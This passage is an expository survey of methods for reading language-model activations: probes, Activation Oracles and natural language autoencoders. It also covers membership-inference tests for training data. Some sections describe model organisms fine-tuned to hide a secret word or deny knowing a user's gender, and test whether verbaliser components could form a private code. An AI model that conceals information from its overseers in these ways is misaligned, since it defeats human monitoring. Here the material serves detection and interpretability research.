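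The counts are also a lower limit on what the states hold. Breaking each of the same states down into a combination of up to 25 word directions recovered almost 19 of the earlier words in both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. When Wang and Reid had read only some of Mamba-1's layers, the top-five count was 0.3 instead of 7.5. Finding nothing in a few layers of a recurrent model is therefore weak evidence that the words are gone.

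## Reading the content of a state in words

An investigator may only want to know whether a prompt was about medicine, or what the model concluded from it, rather than its exact words. That conclusion may not appear in the prompt, as with *Seattle* in the recurrent state of Mamba-2. She can use a probe to test the state for one chosen property, or use a second language model, called an activation verbaliser, to describe the state or answer questions about it in sentences.

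### Linear probes and control tasks

Suppose she wants to know whether prompts mention a medicine. She collects some that do and some that don't, runs them through the model, and saves one hidden state h from each, always from the same layer and position. A linear probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here w is a list of numbers as long as h, b is a single number, and p is the estimated probability that the prompt mentions a medicine. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average of

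−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

where y is 1 for prompts with a medicine and 0 for the others. Each example moves w by a small multiple of (y − p)h, so an example the probe already gets right has little effect.

A probe can score highly even if the state contains little information about the property. With 4,096 numbers in h, a linear probe can usually fit any labels on up to about 4,000 examples, even random ones, so only its accuracy on new examples counts. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a probe trained to detect when a user's stated preference had swayed a model's answer. It scored 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but this was on its own training examples, and the post warns that the score may reflect memorisation.

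New examples don't remove the problem if they contain the same words as the old ones. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure it. Suppose a probe labels each word in a sentence by its part of speech. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe on those labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can do well only by learning which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. Scores of 95% on the real task and 90% on the control are much weaker evidence about the states than scores of 95% and 60%. They found that linear probes were more selective than probes with a hidden layer, which can memorise more.

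The medicine probe could also succeed by detecting hospitals, so the investigator should test it on hospital prompts without medicines. She needs labelled examples for every question she wants to ask. A verbaliser removes the need for separate labelled examples for each question, but it is far more able than a linear probe to produce content that is not in the state.

### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer free-form questions about activations. An oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation vᵢ to the placeholder's own state hᵢ:

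hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ/‖vᵢ‖

The scaling gives vᵢ the same length as hᵢ, so activations from different layers have comparable strength. The oracle's remaining layers then process the prompt as usual.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about instructions the target model had been given in a conversation, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification tasks. In the largest group, around 600,000 examples, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the text that produced the activations. These examples need no human labels, but they train the oracle to recover nearby text, which makes its later successes harder to interpret.

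To test an oracle on something that isn't in the text, researchers use model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden property. Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle on 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as *moon*, without saying it. The word didn't appear in the fine-tuning data either. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original Gemma, yet it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals.

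In a second test, the target followed an encoded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best such method. In a third, the target had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it. On one of the three tests, the oracle did worse, despite its access to internals, than a method that made the target finish a user message beginning with words like "The secret is".

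Karvonen and colleagues also tested the oracle on facts that a model had learned from fine-tuning. They invented 100 people, gave each a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned models on 500 biographies and interviews per person. The test prompt gave only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle had to name one of that person's attributes from the model's activations. For the open models, accuracy was about 14%, compared with 5% for a copy of the model without oracle training. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared an attribute, so 5% is close to chance. Accuracy was 35% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, but the amount of oracle training made no clear difference for that model. The fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly, so asking a model directly works far better when it isn't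 withholding information.

Oracles rarely signal doubt. Karvonen and colleagues did not train theirs to express uncertainty, and it often answered even when its confidence was low. The LessWrong post classed 49% of 77 answers about a model's reasoning as vague or generic. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training data, supplied more layers and adjusted the injection formula. They describe the resulting oracle as much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

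### Natural language autoencoders

Oracle training needs questions with known answers, but nobody has a list of everything an activation encodes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) presents a method that needs no such questions. It scores a description by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

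A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives one activation h in place of a token's embedding and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor is cut off at the layer that h came from. It reads z, and a learned linear map turns its final hidden state into an estimate ĥ. Training minimises the average of

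‖h − ĥ‖²

with every activation scaled to length 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received a deep-layer activation as an input embedding. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and summarise the features a model would need to predict what comes next. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this initial training, the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

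The next stage uses reinforcement learning, because text consists of separate tokens and a gradient can't pass back through it to the verbaliser. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from each one. Descriptions that lead to smaller errors earn higher rewards, and training makes them more likely. In the same round, an ordinary gradient step moves the reconstructor's estimates closer to the true activations. A penalty for drifting from the summary-trained verbaliser helps keep the text readable. This stage raised the variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8.

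The loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even to be in English, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it seems to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Themes, details and repetition

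The descriptions still contain many false statements. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, in which the source text was a notice about a Korean language programme that mentioned Cornell gift cards. The verbaliser correctly described a university event promoting Korean, but placed it at UC Berkeley and Loyola. These locations are confabulations, meaning statements that are specific and plausible but false, and a reader without the notice could not have spotted them.

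Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied such errors in descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. They ran the verbaliser on ordinary text, and a smaller model split each description into claims and checked them against that text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. False claims were usually related to the subject of the text. For instance, one description of a passage on Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims hardly changed during training, even as reconstruction improved.

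The researchers described the last ten tokens of each text separately and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared in the descriptions of the earlier nine. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

They also tried to use the reconstructor as a fact-checker by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much the reconstruction error grew. On average, deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, but the results for a single text were too noisy to determine whether a particular claim was true.

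Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, separated two abilities that this test combines. A released reconstructor matched an activation to its own description rather than to another activation's in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim changed, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is just 1.5 standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. Denamganaï assumed that every original description was true. If some of the changed claims were originally false, the test understates the reconstructor's accuracy, though the reconstructor is probably still unreliable.

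*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) draws the same distinction in general terms. A text can contain enough information to pick out an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does. Denamganaï's result shows how this can happen in practice. Changing *warfarin* to *aspirin* barely changes a description, so the reconstructed activation may hardly move, although the change matters a great deal to a reader. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges faithfulness claim by claim, since a high reconstruction score would only support the description as a whole.

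Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding accuracy directly, using a judge model that read the source text and gave the verbaliser credit for true claims and penalties for false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, false claims became rarer mainly because the descriptions became vaguer. For example, the Korean notice was described as an event in a "likely university setting". When they trained for 500 rounds without the judge and added it only for 50 final rounds, the checkable claims became substantially more accurate with little increase in vagueness.

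Longer training isn't always better either. The verbaliser became better early in training at conveying how Qwen had solved a mathematics problem, or when a book was written, but then became worse, even as reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information contributes little to reconstruction, so the verbaliser replaces it with information that contributes more.

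### Choosing which tokens to read

A verbaliser describes one activation at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and they consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. For longer texts, an investigator has to choose which activations to describe.

In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated 4.7 million descriptions, covering every token of the transcripts in four collections. Two collections contained prompt injections, instructions an attacker plants in the text to hijack the model. The third contained lies, and the fourth came from secret-word model organisms. A judge model read each description alone and decided whether it was about the threat. In one injection collection, the judge decided that descriptions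 of tokens inside the planted instruction were about the threat 13 to 66 times as often as descriptions of tokens outside it.

The researchers compared several ways of choosing tokens in advance. Some used the model's uncertainty, its attention or the size of its activations. A simpler method used only a token's place in the conversation, such as whether it belonged to the user's message, the reply or the formatting between them. This method usually did better and doesn't require running the model. Success meant finding at least one relevant description. On three of the four collections, reading the 5% of tokens this method chose kept at least 95.8% of the success rate of reading every token. For the secret words, reading a random 5% kept only 59% of that rate.

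But one relevant description is weak evidence if repetition is the main sign that a claim is true. When Torrielli and colleagues required three relevant descriptions, the same 5% kept 57% of the success rate for secret words and 79% for the first injection collection. An investigator who relies on repeated claims therefore needs to read more than the minimum.

The secret-word results are also the best evidence that verbalisers can read something that isn't in the text. Torrielli and colleagues fine-tuned four models to hide a secret word, with a separate version of each for *moon*, *ship* and *snow*. They then used verbalisers trained only on the original models to describe the states of these twelve versions. The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. These figures are not comparable with the oracle's 21%, which counts answers to a direct question.

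The three organisms built from one model received the same prompts, none of which contained any of the three words. At those shared positions, the verbaliser named the organism's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another organism's word at most 2.8% of the time. The text and the verbaliser were the same in all three cases, so the difference must have come from the activations.

Bazzani and Mossing found the word far more often in activations from the start of the model's reply than in those from anywhere else, so averaging activations over a longer stretch made it harder to recover. But when a model had invented a fact in its reply, descriptions of any token in the invented passage were about equally likely to reveal this, and averaging helped until the window became longer than the passage. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina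 and colleagues (2026) recovered most organisms' words by describing how the organisms' activations differed from those of the original models.

### What a verbaliser could have guessed

A verbaliser is a language model that has already learned about the world and what texts usually contain. The main objection to these methods is that it may give an answer it could have produced without any specific information from the activation.

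Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier verbalisers on questions such as which currency a country uses. LIT, a forerunner of Activation Oracles, trains a model on questions about activations. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model that has had no such training. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the model only the input text and the question. On Llama-3.1-8B, this copy and LIT both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. On Ministral-8B, the copy averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

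They then trained an inverter to reconstruct the input text from the hidden states of Llama's layer 15, and gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama, which again averaged 64%. A verbaliser could therefore reach its score by recovering the words and answering from its own knowledge. For these questions, the score can't show whether the target model had worked out the currency.

A better test uses facts that the target has learned and the verbaliser hasn't. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on three sets of fictional people. In the first, attributes matched what a name would suggest. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third, they made up both the names and the attributes. The table gives the accuracy at naming a person's country:

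| Facts the target model learned | Input text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attributes that fit the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled attributes | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT's 72% score falls almost to zero when names no longer hint at the answer, so it is weak evidence that LIT read the target's knowledge. Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, with a verbaliser that had learned facts about the made-up people and a target that hadn't. LIT still gave the matching attribute 27% of the time on average. Some of those matches may be luck, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the target's activations could not have supplied the facts.

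The LessWrong post tested Activation Oracles with text that stayed the same while the model's situation changed. Some problems contained all the necessary information, and others left out something essential, such as the length of a swimming pool. The researchers found 54 neutral fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in answers to both kinds of problem, and asked the oracle whether information was missing. The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases, even though the activations came from different situations.

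An oracle given no activations sometimes revealed more than the oracle that received them when asked about topics that Chinese models avoid, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it could draw on the same knowledge of these events as the target model. Its fine-tuning had apparently weakened its reluctance to discuss them.

The same researchers did find some evidence that an oracle can pick up information beyond what the text reveals. At about 2,300 points where a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, they asked an oracle why. Roughly 10% of the answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after they removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. In another test, they added a pirate-related vector to a model's activations, too weakly to change the text noticeably. The oracle detected the change,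 while a language model that read only the text did not.

In reply, supporters of verbalisers first point to the secret-word result on identical prompts, which neither text recovery nor the verbaliser's own knowledge can explain. However, that result depends on model organisms, whose fine-tuning for one narrow behaviour may leave unusually readable traces. Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit this effect by using organisms whose fine-tuning data was 90% ordinary chat.

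Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. They gave it either the document or an autoencoder's descriptions of a few of its own activations on that document. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, which suggests that its activations held information that it could not report when asked. But the autoencoder's verbaliser had extra training in describing texts, and might have inferred the age or the period itself from the style it recovered. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen when given just the documents, so an investigator who has the document would do better to give it to Opus.

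A third reply applies only to autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an answer to a question. Asking an oracle whether a model takes its user to be Russian suggests a plausible answer, whereas an autoencoder's verbaliser gets no such hint. Repeated mentions of Russian in its descriptions are therefore harder to dismiss, though the verbaliser could still be guessing from text it has recovered.

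Even a correct description may not explain why a model behaved as it did. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the behaviour of the model in the transcript. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the function's inputs were renamed from *max* and *min* to *a* and *b*. Opus predicted no better with the outputs of Activation Oracles or autoencoders than with the transcript alone. These outputs usually mentioned both the changed feature and the behaviour, but when the change did matter, the autoencoder's descriptions stated a causal link only 0.6% of the time.

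How much the objection matters depends on whether the investigator already has the prompt. If she does and wants to know how the model interpreted it, a verbaliser that only recovers the prompt is useless to her. If she has lost the prompt and wants to know what it was about, recovering it is her goal, and her main worry is confabulation. In both cases, she needs to know what the verbaliser would have written without this particular activation.

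### How to check a reading

Suppose an investigator has the hidden states of a lost medical prompt, and the verbaliser's first description mentions warfarin. She should choose which other tokens to examine before reading any more descriptions, so that she doesn't stop as soon as she finds support for warfarin. A reasonable choice is the end of the user's message, the formatting tokens after it, the start of the reply, and some evenly spaced tokens elsewhere.

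She then splits each description into single claims and counts how often each one recurs. "The text is about a medicine" might appear in 18 of 20 descriptions and "the medicine is warfarin" in six. The count is only a guide to whether a claim is correct, because the states of neighbouring tokens share much of their content and can cause the verbaliser to repeat a mistake.

An investigator using an oracle can also sample several answers to the same question and check whether they agree. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp recommend having the oracle score each possible answer directly if the investigator can list them in advance. For free-text answers, agreement among 20 samples gave the best-calibrated confidence, after tuning on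 five known secret words.

She then runs a shuffled-activation control, like the one for embedding inverters, by giving the verbaliser activations from other prompts at corresponding positions and counting the same claims. Swapping whole activations between prompts is better than scrambling the numbers inside one. A scrambled activation is unlike anything the verbaliser was trained on, so almost any real activation would seem informative by comparison.

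The choice of control prompts determines what the comparison can show. If they are recipes, a difference shows only that the lost prompt was medical. If they are questions about other blood thinners and *warfarin* still appears in five of 20 descriptions, the original six mentions are hardly evidence that the lost prompt was about warfarin. If she uses an oracle, she should also ask it the same question without giving it any activations.

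Finally, she needs a check that does not depend on the verbaliser. The autoencoder's reconstructor is unsuitable because it barely distinguishes a description from the same description with one claim changed. If she has the model's weights and a state for every token, she can search for the exact text by comparing states, which would identify the drug. With a single state, she can train a probe to distinguish prompts about warfarin from otherwise identical prompts about other blood thinners, and test it on wordings not used in training. If the probe can't distinguish the drugs, she can still report that the prompt was probably about a blood thinner, but she should leave out the name.

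## Testing whether a particular text was in the training data

An investigator who already has a text can test whether the model treats it like a text from its training data. This is called membership inference. Texts in the training data are members, and all others are non-members. The investigator can't search for a training document token by token, as she can for a prompt.

### The membership game

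Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define the task as a game between a challenger and a tester. For texts, it runs as follows:

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a large population of texts and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, he picks a text from the training set, and on tails, he draws a new one from the same population.
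3. The tester receives the text. She can query the model and draw other texts from the population, and she has to guess how the coin landed.

Because the texts that were in the training data and the texts that weren't come from the same population, a tester who ignores the model can't expect to be right more than half the time. Many studies of language models have instead drawn the two kinds of text from different populations, which seriously affected their results.

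Most tests compute a score for each text and flag it as a member of the training data if the score exceeds a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. The AUC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

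A test can score above chance on averages of this kind without reliably identifying members. Carlini and colleagues tried a simple test on an image classifier, and it guessed correctly 60% of the time. But of the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members, only 48% were. The test was reliable only when it ruled images out. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, at which this test found no members.

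### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

The simplest test uses the model's loss on the text, which is the average of −log p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. Training lowers the loss on the texts in the training data, so the test flags texts whose loss is below a fixed threshold. But loss depends mostly on how predictable a text is, so a standard privacy notice that the model has never processed can easily have a lower loss than a poem from its training data.

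Some variants try to correct for this using only the target model. The zlib test divides the loss by the text's compressed size. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, on the theory that an unfamiliar text contains a few very surprising words.

A better correction is to measure the loss on the same text under a reference model trained without it:

s(x) = ℓ_reference(x) − ℓ_target(x)

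If the privacy notice has a loss of 1.5 under both models, its score is 0. If the poem has a loss of 4.2 under the reference model and 4.0 under the target model, its score is 0.2. The comparison works best when the two models differ in little besides whether they were trained on the text.

A gap of 0.2 may still be ordinary for one text and remarkable for another, because models trained on different data always disagree somewhat. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) stresses how much a test gains from a separate threshold for each item. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, estimates what is normal for each item with shadow models, the imitation models that Shokri and colleagues had used in 2016. The tester trains many of them on random datasets, some including the text and some not, and records each one's loss on it. She fits a normal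 distribution to each group and compares how well the two explain the target's loss ℓ:

Λ = N(ℓ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(ℓ; μ_out, σ_out²)

Here N(ℓ; μ, σ²) is the density at ℓ of a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A value of Λ above 1 favours membership. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test based on the loss catches more members at the same false-positive rate, provided the two distributions are right.

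Suppose the target's loss on a text is 2.05, and both groups of shadow models have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the shadow models average 2.0 when trained on the text and 2.3 when trained without it, Λ is e³, or about 20, which is good evidence of membership. If they average 1.95 with it and 2.05 without it, Λ is about 0.6, which is slight evidence against membership. A single loss threshold would give the same answer in both cases. On image classifiers, LiRA identified about ten times as many members at low false-positive rates as earlier tests did.

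Training the shadow models takes the most compute. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes an "offline" version that takes less compute and needs only models trained without the text. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* that, with one such model and the same σ for every text, the offline version ranks texts exactly as the reference comparison does.

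### Tests on activations and attention

All these tests use only the model's output probabilities, and access to the weights usually adds little. *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) offers a theoretical reason, showing that under idealised assumptions the best possible test needs only the model's loss on the text. Real networks may not satisfy those assumptions, so researchers have also looked in models' internal states for signs that a text was in the training data.

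In *LUMIA*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024) run each text through the model and average the hidden states over all tokens within each layer. They train one probe per layer on labelled members and non-members, and report the AUC of the best layer. They call the probes linear, but each is a small neural network. The table gives their results for Pythia-12B, an open model with public training data, on MIMIR, a collection of labelled texts that Duan and colleagues released in 2024. The middle column gives the best result from four tests that use only outputs, one of which uses a reference model.

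| Texts | Loss alone | Best output test | LUMIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.578 | 0.570 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.770 |
| PubMed | 0.506 | 0.559 | 0.580 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.600 |
| arXiv | 0.527 | 0.555 | 0.577 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.485 | 0.514 | 0.600 |
| Hacker News | 0.512 | 0.549 | 0.584 |

LUMIA does better than the loss alone on every kind of text. Its AUC is only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than that of the best output test on four of them, and no higher on Wikipedia. Some of that lead may be luck. Each run scored about 400 texts, so chance alone moves an AUC by about 0.03, and picking the best of 36 layers tends to inflate the result.

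A bigger problem is that the probes are trained on labelled texts, whereas a loss threshold is not. Hidden states encode the text itself, so a probe can learn to separate the two groups by differences in wording that have nothing to do with the model's training. The right control is a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the text. On WikiMIA, another common test set, such a classifier scored 0.987 and LUMIA scored 0.99.

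The stricter versions of MIMIR have the same weakness. They exclude non-members that share many short word sequences with the training data, which makes the remaining non-members unusual. Moving from the mildest filter to the strictest raised the AUC on PubMed from 0.51 to 0.78 for the loss and from 0.58 to 0.98 for LUMIA. The model was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the choice of texts.

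*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses attention instead. It trains a classifier on how much each attention pattern changes from one layer to the next and how dropping or replacing tokens affects it. The classifier's AUC reached 0.996 on WikiMIA and averaged 0.87 on MIMIR with a Pythia model of 6.9 billion weights, compared with 0.70 for the best output test. This classifier also learns from labels, so both figures need the text-only control. On GitHub files it scored 0.99 whether or not the model's developers had removed duplicates from the training data. The paper concludes that removing duplicates is a weak defence, but a classifier that detected differences between the files themselves would give the same result.

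Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that internal states add information beyond a model's outputs, in *When Routing Reveals Membership*. They studied mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router uses each token's hidden state to choose a few of many subnetworks to process it. They fine-tuned copies of three such models on known data and recorded how much of each text the router sent to each subnetwork. Classifiers that used only the text stayed near chance. Adding the router data to a strong combination of output tests raised the true-positive rate by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 1%. For one model on arXiv papers, it rose from 86.9% to 95.3%. The gain remained when training left the router's weights unchanged, so the information must have come from the hidden states.

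That gain remains after the control, but it concerns fine-tuning data, which output tests already detect well. For pretraining data, the results of LUMIA and AttenMIA are too confounded to establish a gain. Tests that use gradients are also confounded. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) tests membership by the size and location of the gradients a text produces, and acknowledges that the text's difficulty interferes with the result.

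### Faint traces and flawed test sets

Developers usually pretrain a language model in about one pass over a vast collection of text, so most texts influence the weights only once. As a result, the model predicts its training data barely better than new text of the same kind. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio between the model's loss on training data and its loss on new data. Testers also can't easily train realistic shadow models, because training is expensive and they rarely know what data to use.

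It is often unclear whether a text counts as a member of the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a non-member may overlap heavily with the training data, while a reworded member may keep its sensitive content but no longer match the original. If a model trained on reviews that quote a novel's first page, the page is effectively a member even though the novel is not. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership tests frequently flag non-members that closely resemble a member. Such a test can show that a model has memorised something similar to the text, but can't identify which item it trained on.

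For several years, flawed test sets made membership tests look more accurate than they were. WikiMIA, for example, takes its members from Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and its non-members from articles written after the start of 2023, so the two groups differ in style and in the events they mention. Das and colleagues trained a classifier on word counts alone. Without querying any model, it identified 94.7% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, far more than the best published attack on that test set.

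*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious flaw, in which removing duplicates can make the training and held-out portions differ even though the original split was random. If both copies of a rare document are in the training portion, one is removed, but if both are in the held-out portion and researchers compare that portion only with the training data, both stay. The paper cites a word-count classifier that, because of this difference, reached an AUC of 0.86 on one version of MIMIR.

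Their own solution uses the random order in which a model processes its training data. They take a copy of the model saved partway through training and treat the texts it had already processed as members and the later ones as non-members. On Pythia, text-only classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505 with this split, close to chance, as they should when the split is random. Six published membership tests scored between 0.487 and 0.513 on models of up to 2.8 billion weights, and none was significantly better than chance.

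Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report somewhat better results in *OLMo-Detect*. They matched members and non-members of the open OLMo 2 models' training data by quality, date and vocabulary as far as the data allowed, and word counts again gave no advantage. Two of the 18 tests tied for the best average AUC, 0.68, and one of them was the simple zlib test. The zlib test averaged 0.59 on data from the main pretraining stage and 0.78 on data from a later stage that included curated mathematics problems, which were by far the easiest to detect. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs moved by up to 0.42, so a mismatch can affect the score more than membership does.

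### What the strongest tests achieve

These failures could mean that the tests are weak or that there is no evidence to find. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) investigates this by running LiRA at a scale out of reach of ordinary testers. The team trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion weights. Each model trained on a random half of a pool of web texts, so every text was a member for about half the models and a non-member for the rest.

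With 128 shadow models and one pass over the data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 across model sizes, with no steady trend. For a model with 140 million weights, doubling the number of shadow models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so more shadow models would hardly have helped. Increasing the number of passes from one to ten helped much more, raising the AUC for a model of that size from 0.573 to 0.797.

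LiRA's verdicts on individual texts were less impressive. Of the 1,000 texts it scored highest for the 140-million-weight model after one pass through the training data, 713 were in that data, an error rate of 29%. About 500 would be expected by chance.

Banaei and colleagues studied how much one document changes a real model. The Allen Institute for AI has published OLMo 2 1B together with its training data and the order in which the model processed it. Banaei and colleagues reran the final stage of its pretraining, which covers 50 billion tokens. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents of similar type, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin for each pair to decide which document would replace a small piece of the original data and which would be held out. The institute's own run used the same data in the same order apart from these replacements, so its model served as a near-ideal reference.

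The analysis covered 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before. The model then trained once on one document from each pair. Training raised that document's log-probability by 0.0221 per token more than its partner's. For a document of 1,000 tokens, this adds up to about 22, or a factor of about 4 billion in the probability of the exact text. The trained document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

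Even so, the reference comparison had an AUC of 0.767 and caught only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Members were hard to identify because the log-probabilities of held-out documents also rose, by an average of 0.0243 per token, and the rise varied widely between documents. This rise came mostly from training on related documents, so a member's gain looks much like that of a non-member on a similar subject. For arXiv papers, this indirect gain was 0.0421 per token, larger than the effect of membership itself.

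Without a reference model, the loss gave an AUC of only 0.519. The results also depended on the type of text. With a separate threshold for each source, the reference comparison identified 52% of Stack Exchange posts, which are short and formulaic, and 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Repetition mattered even more. For arXiv papers, the true-positive rate rose from 6% after one copy to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each of the higher levels.

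Hayes and colleagues found that texts from late in training were easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues found almost no such difference at the end of their run. Early documents initially had a larger effect on the model because the learning rate was higher, but they lost about four-fifths of that effect as training continued, which cancelled the advantage. Later training to turn the model into an assistant left 89% of the average effect in place, so a developer can't count on such training to remove the evidence.

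### How far to trust a flagged text

Suppose a test has a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That is better than the best result of Banaei and colleagues at the same false-positive rate, which was 2.9%. If a share π of the candidate texts are members, the chance that a flagged text is a member is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

where T and F are the two rates. If half the candidates are members, this is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.0005), or 98%.

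Now suppose one candidate in a thousand is a member. Out of a million candidates, 1,000 are members, and the test flags 50 of them along with 999 of the 999,000 non-members. Only 50 of the 1,049 flagged texts, or about 5%, are members. The test is the same in both cases, so a tester who reports a flag also has to justify her estimate of π. A novelist whose book was in a collection the developer is known to have downloaded can reasonably start from a high estimate, but someone who checks every page of a large website against a model probably can't.

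The absence of a flag is very weak evidence that a text was not in the training data, because the test misses 95% of members. If half the candidates are members, an unflagged text still has a 49% chance of being one.

### Evidence that can support a claim of use

The calculation above treats the false-positive rate as known, but Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that in a real dispute it isn't. To measure it, the novelist would need to know how the test behaves on similar models that were not trained on her book. She doesn't know what else was in the training data, and she can't afford to retrain a large model without the book. If she tests other books instead, they may differ from hers in date or style, the same flaw that undermined WikiMIA. Rezaei and Liu add that a developer accused in court could show that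 the test often flags texts that were not in the training data but resemble texts that were.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a text was in the training data: strings planted for the purpose, watermarks in that data, and extraction of the text from the model. The first two work because the owner makes a random choice before training.

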